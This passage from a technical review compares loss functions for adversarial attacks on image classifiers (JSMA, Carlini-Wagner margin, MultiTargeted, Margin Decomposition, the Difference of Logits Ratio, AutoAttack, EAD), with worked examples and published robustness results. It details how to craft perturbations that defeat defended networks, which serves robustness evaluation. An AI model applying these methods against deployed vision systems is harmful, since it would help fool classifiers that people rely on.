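JSMA rejects the first pixel because $\beta$ is positive, and $\beta$ is positive only because the pixel raises "ship" from −100 to −93, which has no effect on the label. It chooses the second pixel, which closes the gap between "cat" and "dog" less than a fifth as fast. Carlini and Wagner call it "perhaps surprising" that this version works on ordinary networks at all. It does work there, but on MNIST it changed 56 pixels on average, while their own attack changed 16. Distillation multiplies the irrelevant slopes along with the relevant ones, and the attack then rejects useful pixels so often that it fails.

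JSMA's failure is an argument against counting classes that cannot win, but not against counting more than one rival. The summed margin would choose the first pixel too, since "cat" is the only class above the target. The rules differ in the weight they give to each logit. For logits of 5, 4.9, 4 and −20, with the third class as the target, the weights are:

| Rule | Logit 5 | Logit 4.9 | Target, logit 4 | Logit −20 |
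|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Summed margin | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.84 | less than $10^{-11}$ |
| JSMA's $\beta$ | 1 | 1 | counted separately | 1 |

The margin gives no weight to a class that trails the leading rival by a tenth of a logit, even though that class will probably lead after the next step, while JSMA gives full weight to a class that trails by 25 logits. The summed margin and cross-entropy avoid both errors. Cross-entropy does so by weighting each class by its probability.

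In cross-entropy, a class whose logit is far below the others has almost no influence on the gradient. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which studies attacks on systems that combine the predictions of several models, uses the margin in its PGD attack on the ground that it concentrates on the two most likely classes "instead of penalizing all classes equally". That phrase describes JSMA's rule better than cross-entropy, though the margin did produce the stronger attacks in that setting.

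## Untargeted attacks: which wrong class to aim at

An untargeted attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the correct one. It does not have to bring several rivals down together, so the alternation that can stall a targeted attack is less of a danger. The difficulty lies in choosing which class to push up. Carlini and Wagner avoided that choice by attacking the wrong classes one by one, but many later evaluators use a single loss for all of them, the untargeted margin:

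$$\max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y$$

The untargeted margin is the highest wrong logit minus the logit of the correct class *y*. A fixed-budget attack maximises it and succeeds once it is above zero. A minimum-perturbation attack uses the negative of this margin in place of the targeted margin.

For the photograph with logits of 4 for "cat" (the correct class), 2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck", the untargeted margin is 2 − 4 = −2. As long as "dog" has the highest wrong logit, the margin's gradient is $\nabla Z_{dog} - \nabla Z_{cat}$, and "truck" does not affect the search, even if a small change to the image would raise its logit much faster. The attack therefore aims at whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and a small perturbation may not be enough to reach that class.

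### A leading class that cannot win

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate the problem with a single input value and three classes, of which class 0 is correct. The attacker may change the input by $\delta$, at most 1 in either direction. These numbers fit their drawing:

$$Z_1 - Z_0 = -0.5 + 0.4\,\delta, \qquad Z_2 - Z_0 = -0.5 - 0.7\,\delta$$

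Class 1 comes closest to winning at $\delta = 1$, where it still trails by 0.1. Class 2 wins by 0.2 at $\delta = -1$. The untargeted margin is the larger of the two differences, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at $\delta = 0$. From any start to the right of zero, small gradient steps climb to $\delta = 1$ and stop there, with the input still correctly classified, while from any start to the left they reach the adversarial example at $\delta = -1$. A random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$.

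An attacker who uses the same two runs to target each wrong class once always succeeds, because the run that maximises $Z_2 - Z_0$ moves left from every starting point.

Gowal and colleagues also draw a harder case, in which two random starts succeed only 25% of the time. This happens, for example, when the differences are $-0.2 + 0.1\,\delta$ for class 1 and $-1.3 - 1.4\,\delta$ for class 2. Class 1 then leads class 2 except where $\delta < -0.73$, a region that covers 13% of the allowed range. An attack that starts from the original input always fails. An attacker who relies on random starts needs 33 of them for a 99% chance of success, while one attempt per class still takes two runs.

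### MultiTargeted and its theorem

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs PGD with the loss $Z_t - Z_y$ and a new target class *t* at each restart. It is still untargeted, because misclassification as any wrong class counts as success. With *C* classes, trying each wrong class once takes *C* − 1 runs.

Their theorem concerns classifiers whose logits are linear functions of the input. If the allowed region is convex, as it is for the usual limits on $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, then *C* − 1 runs always find the input with the largest untargeted margin, and therefore an adversarial example if one exists. The proof rests on the order of two maximisations:

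$$\max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}}\; \max_{t \ne y}\,(Z_t - Z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \ne y}\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}}\,(Z_t - Z_y)$$

On the right, each run maximises a single linear function over a convex region. Every local maximum is then global, so gradient ascent reaches one from any start, and the attacker keeps the best of the *C* − 1 results. On the left, the attacker maximises the largest of several linear functions, which can have separate peaks at different edges of the region, as the V does. A targeted attack minimises such a function, so on a linear classifier it does not have this problem.

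Gowal and colleagues measured how often the difference matters on a million random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. They drew each weight and bias at random between −1 and 1 and let the input move by up to 1 in either direction. Among inputs with an adversarial example, PGD on the margin with two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time and MultiTargeted 100%. PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, and succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. About half of the attackable inputs therefore had only one reachable wrong class. With more classes, PGD succeeded less often when fewer of them were reachable, so the problem should grow as classifiers become more robust.

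The guarantee extends to a deep network that is linear throughout the allowed region. It is not enough for the set of logits the attacker can produce to be convex, although Gowal and colleagues argue that it is. Suppose a two-class network has a fixed logit for the correct class, and the wrong class's logit rises and falls several times as a pixel changes. The reachable logits form a line segment, which is convex, yet gradient ascent on the pixel can stop at a lower peak.

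For networks in general, either PGD on the margin or MultiTargeted can do better. In a constructed example with two input values and a non-convex region, PGD on the margin finds the best perturbation from more starting points than MultiTargeted does. Shifting the input slightly reverses the advantage.

### Results on trained networks

In October 2019, Gowal and colleagues compared the two attacks on published, adversarially trained networks. Each attack took 1.8 million gradient steps per image on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10. They tuned PGD's loss, optimiser and step size for each network but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The last column counts an image as robust only if every attack they ran on it failed.

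| Network | PGD | MultiTargeted | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted broke about 50 and 60 more images out of 10,000 than PGD did. More restarts would not have made up the difference, because PGD's results had stopped improving. MultiTargeted with a single run per class did better than PGD with hundreds of random restarts.

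On MNIST, PGD was slightly better. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network's logits being far from linear around each image, which makes using many starting points more important than the choice of class. Results on a much smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly support this explanation. With 180,000 steps per image, MultiTargeted reduced that network's accuracy to 73.56%, while PGD reduced it to 74.13%.

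The choice of attack can also change whether one defence looks better than another. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks of the same basic design, one with extra blocks meant to remove noise from its internal features. The network with the extra blocks looked more robust under PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. The extra blocks did make the network harder to push towards random targets. That would leave fewer reachable classes, so an attack using the untargeted margin would be more likely to aim at the wrong one.

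Croce and Hein found the same pattern on a larger set of defences in 2020, using Auto-PGD and a rescaled form of the margin. They compared five restarts of the untargeted loss with one targeted run against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The gap was usually one to four points, but on one CIFAR-10 defence the accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The targeted runs had 900 iterations in total and the untargeted ones 500, which may explain some of the smaller gaps. On MNIST, the untargeted loss was stronger on six of nine networks despite having fewer iterations.

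A search can also escape an unreachable class by changing direction more readily. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept the untargeted margin but combined each new gradient with earlier directions differently from Auto-PGD. The leading wrong class changed more often during their search. With five restarts each, their attack beat Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 defended networks, though by at most one percentage point on CIFAR-100. Their search also moved farther at each step, so the extra switching may be a side effect of the improvement and not its cause.

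### Choosing among 1,000 classes

Running the attack once per wrong class is practical with ten classes. At 100 iterations per run, it takes 900 gradient computations per image, but with 1,000 classes it takes 99,900. An evaluator can stop at the first success, but no run succeeds on a robust image, so good defences take the most computation to test.

The usual shortcut is to attack only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, measured how much this lowers the success rate on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-100, attacking the top three classes in turn achieved 99.5% of the success rate of attacking all 99, in 3.1% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the top three achieved 99.1% in a third of the time.

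The highest wrong-class logit is a good guide on undefended networks too. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) studied attacks that see a network's output probabilities but not its gradients. One such attack, SimBA, makes small random changes and keeps those that lower the correct class's probability. It succeeded on 43% of images against an undefended ResNet-50. When Tariolle and Yger let it run for a few steps and then fixed the leading wrong class as its target, it succeeded on 70%. With a random class as the target, it succeeded on only 14%. Fixing the class early did not help an attack that already used the untargeted margin. It also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained networks, although Tariolle and Yger tested only 50 images there.

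The classes with the highest logits can still be the wrong ones to target. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet images that withstood AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that includes runs against the top nine classes. Runs against the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits succeeded.

Their method ranks classes by estimated distance. In a linear classifier, the $L_2$ distance from an image to the border with class *i* is the gap between the logits divided by the rate at which the gap closes:

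$$\frac{Z_y - Z_i}{\|\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_y\|_2}$$

In the photograph, the logit for "dog" is 2 below the logit for "cat", and the logit for "truck" is 5 below it. If the gap to "dog" closes by 1 per unit of distance and the gap to "truck" by 10, the borders are at distances 2 and 0.5, so "truck" is the better target. Melamed and colleagues compute this ratio of gap to closing rate for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then run Auto-PGD against the nine classes with the smallest ratios. Computing the ratios adds 100 gradient computations to the 900 that the runs need. Melamed and colleagues derived the ratio for $L_2$, but their tests limited $L_\infty$. For $L_\infty$, the same argument would divide the gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences.

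On five ImageNet defences, this attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more, lowering robust accuracy by 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or at most three images in 5,000. Ranking all 1,000 classes instead of 100 made no difference on the one network tested. Attacking only nine classes therefore seems to weaken the attack only slightly on these networks, though the comparison did not include an attack on all 999 wrong classes.

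### Imbalanced gradients

Choosing the best wrong class to aim at does not help if the gradient points away from it. The gradient of the untargeted margin has two terms: $\nabla Z_r$, which raises the logit of the leading wrong class *r*, and $-\nabla Z_y$, which lowers the logit of the correct class. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the case where these terms have opposite signs and one is much larger. The search then follows the larger term, which may lead away from every adversarial example.

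Their toy example has one input value and two classes, and the input may change by at most 2. These formulas behave in the same way:

$$Z_r = -\delta, \qquad Z_y = \min(1.7,\; 1 - 1.4\,\delta)$$

At $\delta = 0$ the margin is −1. Moving right lowers the correct class's logit by 1.4 per unit and the wrong class's by 1, so the margin rises by 0.4 per unit. The attack moves right until it reaches the limit at $\delta = 2$, where the margin is −0.2 and the label is still correct. Moving left lowers the margin at first, because the correct logit rises faster than the wrong one. But the correct logit stops rising once it reaches 1.7, and at $\delta = -2$ the wrong logit is 2, so the attack would have succeeded there. An attack that raised only $Z_r$ would have gone left from the start.

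On real networks, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs and split them by which class's term is larger. They add up the size of the margin's gradient over each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. Several published defences had much higher ratios than a network with ordinary adversarial training. On four of these defences, PGD that only raised the leading wrong logit caused more misclassifications than PGD on the full margin.

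Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition attack, splits each run of 100 steps into two stages:

1. For 20 steps, maximise one term alone. Odd and even restarts alternate between raising the leading wrong logit and lowering the correct one.
2. For the remaining 80 steps, maximise the full margin from the point reached.

In both stages, the step size starts at twice epsilon and falls gradually to zero. In the example, a run that begins by raising $Z_r$ reaches $\delta = -2$, and the full margin then keeps it there.

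### Six of seventeen defences

Ma and colleagues attacked 17 CIFAR-10 defences with an $L_\infty$ epsilon of 8/255. On six of them, Margin Decomposition reduced robust accuracy to more than two percentage points below the best result from four earlier untargeted attacks. The table lists robust accuracy on those six, with MultiTargeted for comparison.

| Defence | PGD on the untargeted margin | Best earlier untargeted attack | Margin Decomposition | MultiTargeted |
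|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12% | 50.85% | 45.07% | 66.30% |
| Feature scattering | 69.56% | 44.89% | 42.16% | 43.37% |
| Bilateral training | 61.50% | 44.73% | 39.39% | 57.51% |
| Sensible training | 60.68% | 46.32% | 39.91% | 48.40% |
| Max-margin training | 48.10% | 46.39% | 43.82% | 42.74% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 50.15% | 19.36% | 17.32% | 17.10% |

For six of the 17 defences, accuracy under Margin Decomposition was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than under the best earlier attack. The two-point threshold is arbitrary, since Jacobian regularisation lost 2.04 points and one of the other eleven defences lost 1.96. The gap to plain PGD on the margin is far larger, at 21 to 28 points for the first four defences in the table. An evaluator who ran only plain PGD would have ranked adversarial interpolation first of the 17, but it ranks tenth under Margin Decomposition.

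Label smoothing is the best-supported cause. It trains a network on labels that give part of the probability to the wrong classes, which encourages the network to give all of them similar logits. Their gradients then become small, and the correct class's term dominates the margin. Adversarial interpolation, feature scattering and bilateral training all use it. To test the explanation, Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without label smoothing:

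| Training | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing appeared to add 5.8 points of robust accuracy to the adversarially trained network, but it added nothing under the stronger attack. Ma and colleagues explain the other three defences more tentatively, suggesting that max-margin and sensible training also make the wrong classes' logits similar and that Jacobian regularisation shrinks the gradients directly.

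More restarts did not solve the problem. On 1,000 images, PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps still left adversarial interpolation at 70.70%. Momentum weakened the attack on three of the four defences tested.

Part of the improvement may come from larger steps. Ma and colleagues ran plain PGD with a step size of 0.8/255, while Margin Decomposition starts at 16/255. Auto-PGD also starts at 16/255, and with the rescaled margin it reduced the accuracy of the adversarial interpolation defence to 52.87% without separating the margin's two terms. That reduction covers 20 of the 28 percentage points between plain PGD and Margin Decomposition. Reversing the order of Margin Decomposition's two stages lowered attack success on the same defence by only two points.

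MultiTargeted, which tries every class, and Margin Decomposition, which separates the margin's two terms, solve different problems. On all eleven defences outside the table, MultiTargeted found lower robust accuracy than Margin Decomposition, though it used more steps per image. On the first four defences in the table, it found higher robust accuracy, by up to 21 points. Ma and colleagues therefore combined the two attacks, so that each run begins by either raising one chosen class's logit or lowering the correct class's. The combination reduced the robust accuracy of adversarial interpolation to 37.54% and that of bilateral training to 37.03%.

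## Cross-entropy, margin and rescaled margin under a fixed budget

Many evaluators now take only the untargeted logit margin from the Carlini-Wagner attack and use it in place of cross-entropy as the loss inside PGD. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) lists the margin as one of the three losses that most evaluators use, along with cross-entropy and a rescaled margin from 2020.

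The budget already limits the distance, so the loss needs no distance term and no constant *c*. It also does not need the cut-off at zero, which was meant to let the distance term take over after success. PGD ignores the size of the gradient, using only the sign at each pixel for $L_\infty$ and rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length for $L_2$. Carlini and Wagner's main argument for the margin, that a gradient of steady size suits a fixed *c*, therefore does not apply here. A loss can still fail if its gradient rounds to zero, and the gradient's direction still depends on how the loss divides its weight among the wrong classes.

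### Multiplying the logits by a constant

Multiplying every logit by a positive constant *a* leaves all predictions unchanged. The margin and its gradient become *a* times as large, but PGD takes the same steps unless *a* is so small that the gradient rounds to zero or so large that it overflows.

Untargeted cross-entropy behaves differently. After the multiplication, its gradient is

$$a \sum_{i \ne y} F^{(a)}_i\,(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_y)$$

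where $F^{(a)}$ stands for the probabilities computed from the multiplied logits. The factor *a* in front has no effect on a sign step, but the probabilities now have different ratios. Take the photograph with logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "truck". The weight on "dog" is 20 times the weight on "truck" at the original scale, 1.35 times at *a* = 0.1 and about $10^{13}$ times at *a* = 10.

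Changing the scale can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the "dog" logit by 1, lowers the "truck" logit by 2 and leaves "cat" unchanged. At the original scale, a cross-entropy step brightens the pixel, since 20 × 1 exceeds 1 × 2. At *a* = 0.1 it darkens the pixel, since 1.35 is less than 2. A margin step brightens it at any scale. In exact arithmetic, cross-entropy weights all wrong classes almost equally when *a* is small and follows the leading wrong class, as the margin does, when *a* is large.

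### The Difference of Logits Ratio

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that, like the predicted class, does not change when someone adds a constant to all logits or multiplies them by a positive one. The margin already survives the addition, because it is a difference. Dividing it by another difference of logits cancels the multiplication as well. The gap between the two highest logits would not work as the divisor, because the ratio would then be −1 for every correctly classified image and have no gradient. They therefore used the gap between the highest and the third-highest:

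$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest logits. This is the Difference of Logits Ratio. For the photograph it is −(4 − 2)/(4 + 1) = −0.4. Adding 10 to each logit gives −(14 − 12)/(14 − 9) = −0.4, and multiplying the original logits by 100 gives −200/500 = −0.4. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and becomes positive when the label changes. It needs at least three classes.

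Since PGD already ignores a constant factor in the margin, the ratio must owe any advantage over the margin to something else. Its denominator changes as the image changes, which alters the direction of the gradient. Let *r* be the leading wrong class and *s* the third-highest class. Differentiating the ratio for a correctly classified image and dropping a positive factor gives

$$\nabla Z_r - q\,\nabla Z_s - (1-q)\,\nabla Z_y, \qquad q = \frac{Z_y - Z_r}{Z_y - Z_s}$$

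For the photograph, *q* is 0.4. The attack raises "dog" with a weight of 1, lowers "cat" with a weight of 0.6, and lowers "truck" with the remaining 0.4. Lowering "truck" does not help change the label. Near the border, *q* approaches zero and the gradient approaches that of the margin.

If the wrong classes have almost equal logits, *q* is close to 1. With logits of 10 for the correct class and 1 and 0.9 for the next two, the weight on the correct class is 0.011. This small weight can help on networks with imbalanced gradients, where the correct class's term dominates the margin and misdirects the search.

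### Three losses on 43 defences

To compare the losses, Croce and Hein attacked 43 networks trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes, using 100 iterations and five restarts. Their attack, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice epsilon and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57 and 70 iterations, and so on. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image so far.

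Mean robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with the ratio. These means hide very uneven results, as a selection of the CIFAR-10 networks shows (rounded to whole percentages):

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| TRADES | 55 | 54 | 54 |
| Feature scattering | 62 | 52 | 49 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69 | 64 | 49 |
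| Bilateral training (the weaker of two networks) | 68 | 64 | 37 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79 | 40 | 45 |

Four of the 43 networks account for about 80% of the gap between cross-entropy and the margin. On the other 39, the margin's advantage averages 0.9 percentage points.

The ratio's lead over the margin is even more concentrated, coming entirely from five networks: feature scattering, adversarial interpolation, sensible training and the two that used bilateral training. All five use defences with imbalanced gradients, which fits the algebra above, although nobody has tested this explanation directly. The plain margin was the stronger attack on at least 18 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at an epsilon of 8/255, by about one point at most.

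Croce and Hein preferred the ratio because its failures were less severe. With the best PGD variant for each loss, the margin was up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. On networks trained for $L_2$ robustness, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

Croce and Hein compared only cross-entropy and the rescaled margin on randomised defences, whose output for the same image varies from run to run. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss. An image just across the decision boundary may return to its correct class on the next run, so the attack has to make the correct class improbable, and maximising cross-entropy does this directly. On one such network, robust accuracy was 7.19% under cross-entropy and 12.63% under the rescaled margin.

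### AutoAttack

The same paper combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings for the evaluator to tune:

1. Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy, run once.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted ratio, run against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, a minimum-perturbation attack, run against the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which changes random squares of pixels and uses the network's outputs but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

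An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The targeted ratio is

$$-\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(Z_{\pi_3} + Z_{\pi_4})}$$

The average in the denominator keeps the loss from being constant when the target is the third-highest class. The numerator is the targeted margin that MultiTargeted uses, so AutoAttack uses this margin only in rescaled form.

On 49 deterministic defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases. The targeted ratio was the most dependable of its four components. It was less than 12 points behind the best component on every network, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

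### A cross-entropy that rescales itself

The ratio looks at three logits at most. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, proposed a loss that is also unaffected by scaling but keeps every class. They divide the logits by $\Delta$, the gap between the two highest, and then apply cross-entropy:

$$L = \text{loss}_{F,y}\left(T \cdot Z / \Delta\right)$$

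The constant *T* is about 1, and the program treats $\Delta$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. For the photograph, $\Delta$ is 2, so the logits become 2, 1 and −0.5 and the probabilities 69%, 25% and 6%. Multiplying the original logits by 100 before rescaling would not change these probabilities. The largest rescaled logit always exceeds the second largest by *T*, so the gradient of an untargeted attack cannot round to zero.

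They tested the loss on 40 defended networks, using PGD with momentum, a shrinking step and 100 iterations. It gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin and the ratio on all 40. On the 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, its robust accuracy was on average 1.0 point lower than the margin's, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. On all 19, it came within 0.6 points of the best result listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks. It did less well on MNIST, where it fell up to 3.8 points short.

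Yu and Xu attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors in the gradient, but their own experiments are evidence against this for most networks. When they varied *T* in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the attack's strength followed much the same pattern in all three, apart from the point at which the gradient vanished. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit, so they can hardly explain why the attack was weaker at small values of *T*. Floating-point error clearly does make cross-entropy fail on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, which has leads in the thousands, but the new loss did no better than the margin there (40.06% against 40.07%).

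A more likely explanation is how the loss weights the wrong classes. At the photograph's original logits, "dog" has 4.5 times the weight of "truck". If the attack brings the logits to 3.1, 3.0 and −1, then $\Delta$ is 0.1 and "truck" has almost no weight. The loss therefore raises the logits of several wrong classes at first, then mainly that of the leading one as the image nears the border. In another of their experiments, the attack became stronger when more logits contributed to the gradient, which supports this explanation. However, they controlled how many logits contributed by rescaling them, so the scale also changed.

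### Changing the loss during a run

An attack can also narrow its aim by switching from cross-entropy to the margin halfway. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate why this helps with a linear classifier of an input (*u*, *v*):

$$Z_1 = 0.3u - 0.3v, \qquad Z_2 = u - 0.01v, \qquad Z_3 = -0.25u + 0.75v$$

The input is (−0.45, −0.8), and class 1 is correct. Class 2 trails it by 0.55 and class 3 by 0.59, but the gap to class 3 closes faster, so the borders are at $L_2$ distances of 0.72 and 0.50. The printed limit of 0.4 rules out any adversarial example and must be an error. With a limit of 0.52, the example works out as follows:

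| Loss | Highest wrong logit minus correct logit at the end |
|---|---|
| Margin | −0.15 |
| Cross-entropy | −0.03 |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | +0.02 |

Steps on the margin move the input towards class 2, which has the higher logit of the two wrong classes but can't be reached within the budget. Cross-entropy gives the two wrong classes similar weights, so its steps move the input towards class 3, but they are also partly directed at class 2, and the input ends up just short of the border. Class 3 now has the higher logit of the two, so steps on the margin from this point can aim at class 3 alone.

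They tested the idea on 25 networks trained for $L_\infty$ robustness, with 100 iterations, a fixed step of a quarter of epsilon and no momentum. Fifty iterations of cross-entropy followed by fifty of the margin beat 100 iterations of either loss alone on all 25. The combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet, compared with the better single loss. Switching from the margin to the ratio changed almost nothing, presumably because the two losses are so similar. The plain margin was stronger than the ratio on all 25 networks.

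Starting with cross-entropy worked better than ending with it on each of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, but most of the gain comes from using two losses. If each loss instead gets its own 50 iterations from the original image, and the attack counts as successful when either run succeeds, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by an average of 0.77 points, about three quarters of the gain from switching losses within a run.

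Antoniou and colleagues suggest that Margin Decomposition, the remedy for imbalanced gradients, may also owe its success to switching between objectives. With the same step sizes, their three-loss attack was stronger than Margin Decomposition on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks. But the 15 include none of the six defences on which Margin Decomposition had helped most, so the comparison doesn't settle whether switching explains its success.

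Yu and Xu also tested six of the CIFAR-10 networks. The alternating attack in the table uses cross-entropy, the margin and the ratio for a third of the run each. All the attacks run for 100 iterations with a step size that shrinks from twice epsilon to zero. Only Yu and Xu's runs, which supply the first four columns, use momentum. The last column gives the best result on RobustBench.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | Ratio | Self-rescaling cross-entropy | Alternating losses | Best known |
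|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.72% | 59.72% | 59.53% |
| Pruning | 59.53% | 58.21% | 58.30% | 57.38% | 57.45% | 57.14% |
| Pre-training | 57.07% | 56.27% | 57.07% | 55.10% | 55.20% | 54.92% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.26% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (ResNet-50) | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.87% | 49.25% |
| YOPO, a faster adversarial training | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.19% | 45.17% | 44.83% |

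The self-rescaling loss and the alternating attack never differ by more than 0.1 points. The methods have different rationales, but such similar results would be expected if both work by moving from many wrong classes to one.

### When the choice matters

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the choice among cross-entropy, the margin and the rescaled margin usually changes robust accuracy by one to three percentage points. That difference is small for a rough estimate, but it is enough to reorder defences that are close together on a leaderboard. No single loss is always the strongest, and cross-entropy beat the margin on the last two networks in the table.

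The choice of loss matters far more when a defence changes the scale or spread of the logits. In Yu and Xu's tests with cross-entropy, hypersphere embedding, a training method that normalises the network's features and weights, has a robust accuracy of 61.43%, close to the 61.60% for training with unlabelled data. The lowest known figures are 53.74% and 59.53% respectively. The margin loss alone reduces the first figure to 55.35%, so a second run with that loss would have exposed most of the overestimate.

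A loss can also fail when the budget is unlimited. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes Auto-PGD runs with cross-entropy at an epsilon of 255/255, which allows any image. Robust accuracy on one network did not reach zero, even after extensive tuning. The researchers then switched to what they call a modified Difference of Logits Ratio, which has no denominator and is therefore the plain margin.

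### What evaluators use in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual test, and its two Auto-PGD losses are cross-entropy and the ratio. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it the standard evaluation protocol, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) lists the same four components it had in 2020. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes cross-entropy, the untargeted margin, AutoAttack, and the minimum-margin attack of Gao and colleagues, which needs less computation. Neither the self-rescaling loss nor the alternating scheme has been added to AutoAttack.

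Plain PGD can still greatly overestimate robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a fast, single-step method kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. The loss may explain only part of this gap, since AutoAttack also tries nine target classes.

*Less is more?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each component of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained networks, the two Auto-PGD stages produced almost all the successful attacks. On one of them, at an $L_\infty$ epsilon of 8/255, cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6% of images, and adding the targeted ratio raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack added nothing, but they increased the number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. On a fourth network, whose defence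 relies on gradient masking, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Dropping FAB and Square Attack therefore saves most of the computation, but is safe only if the gradients are already known to be sound.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses the full AutoAttack for its $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ rankings. It accepts only defences with generally nonzero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the network, because other defences often only make gradient-based attacks harder. The highest robust accuracy in its CIFAR-10 list for $L_\infty$ at 8/255 is 73.71%, while an ordinarily trained network scores 0.00%. The leaderboard also accepts results from stronger attacks designed for a particular defence and reports the lowest known accuracy. An attack with a newer loss can therefore lower a defence's score without replacing either of the losses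 in AutoAttack.

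## Comparison with other minimum-perturbation attacks

AutoAttack tests a network at one fixed distance, while a minimum-perturbation attack has to balance causing misclassification against keeping the perturbation small. Carlini and Wagner set this balance with the constant *c* and repeat the whole minimisation for each value they try. Most later attacks are designed to reach the same distances in a single run.

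### Attacks that keep the penalty

The elastic-net attack, introduced in *EAD*, minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective with one extra term:

$$c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \beta \|\delta\|_1$$

Here $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and *f* is the logit margin with its cut-off. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the first two terms.
2. Move every pixel back towards its original value by $\beta$, and restore any pixel whose change is smaller than $\beta$.

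Resetting slightly changed pixels to their original values leaves fewer pixels altered. The attack needs the same search over *c* as the Carlini-Wagner attack, and with $\beta = 0$ its objective is that attack's $L_2$ objective.

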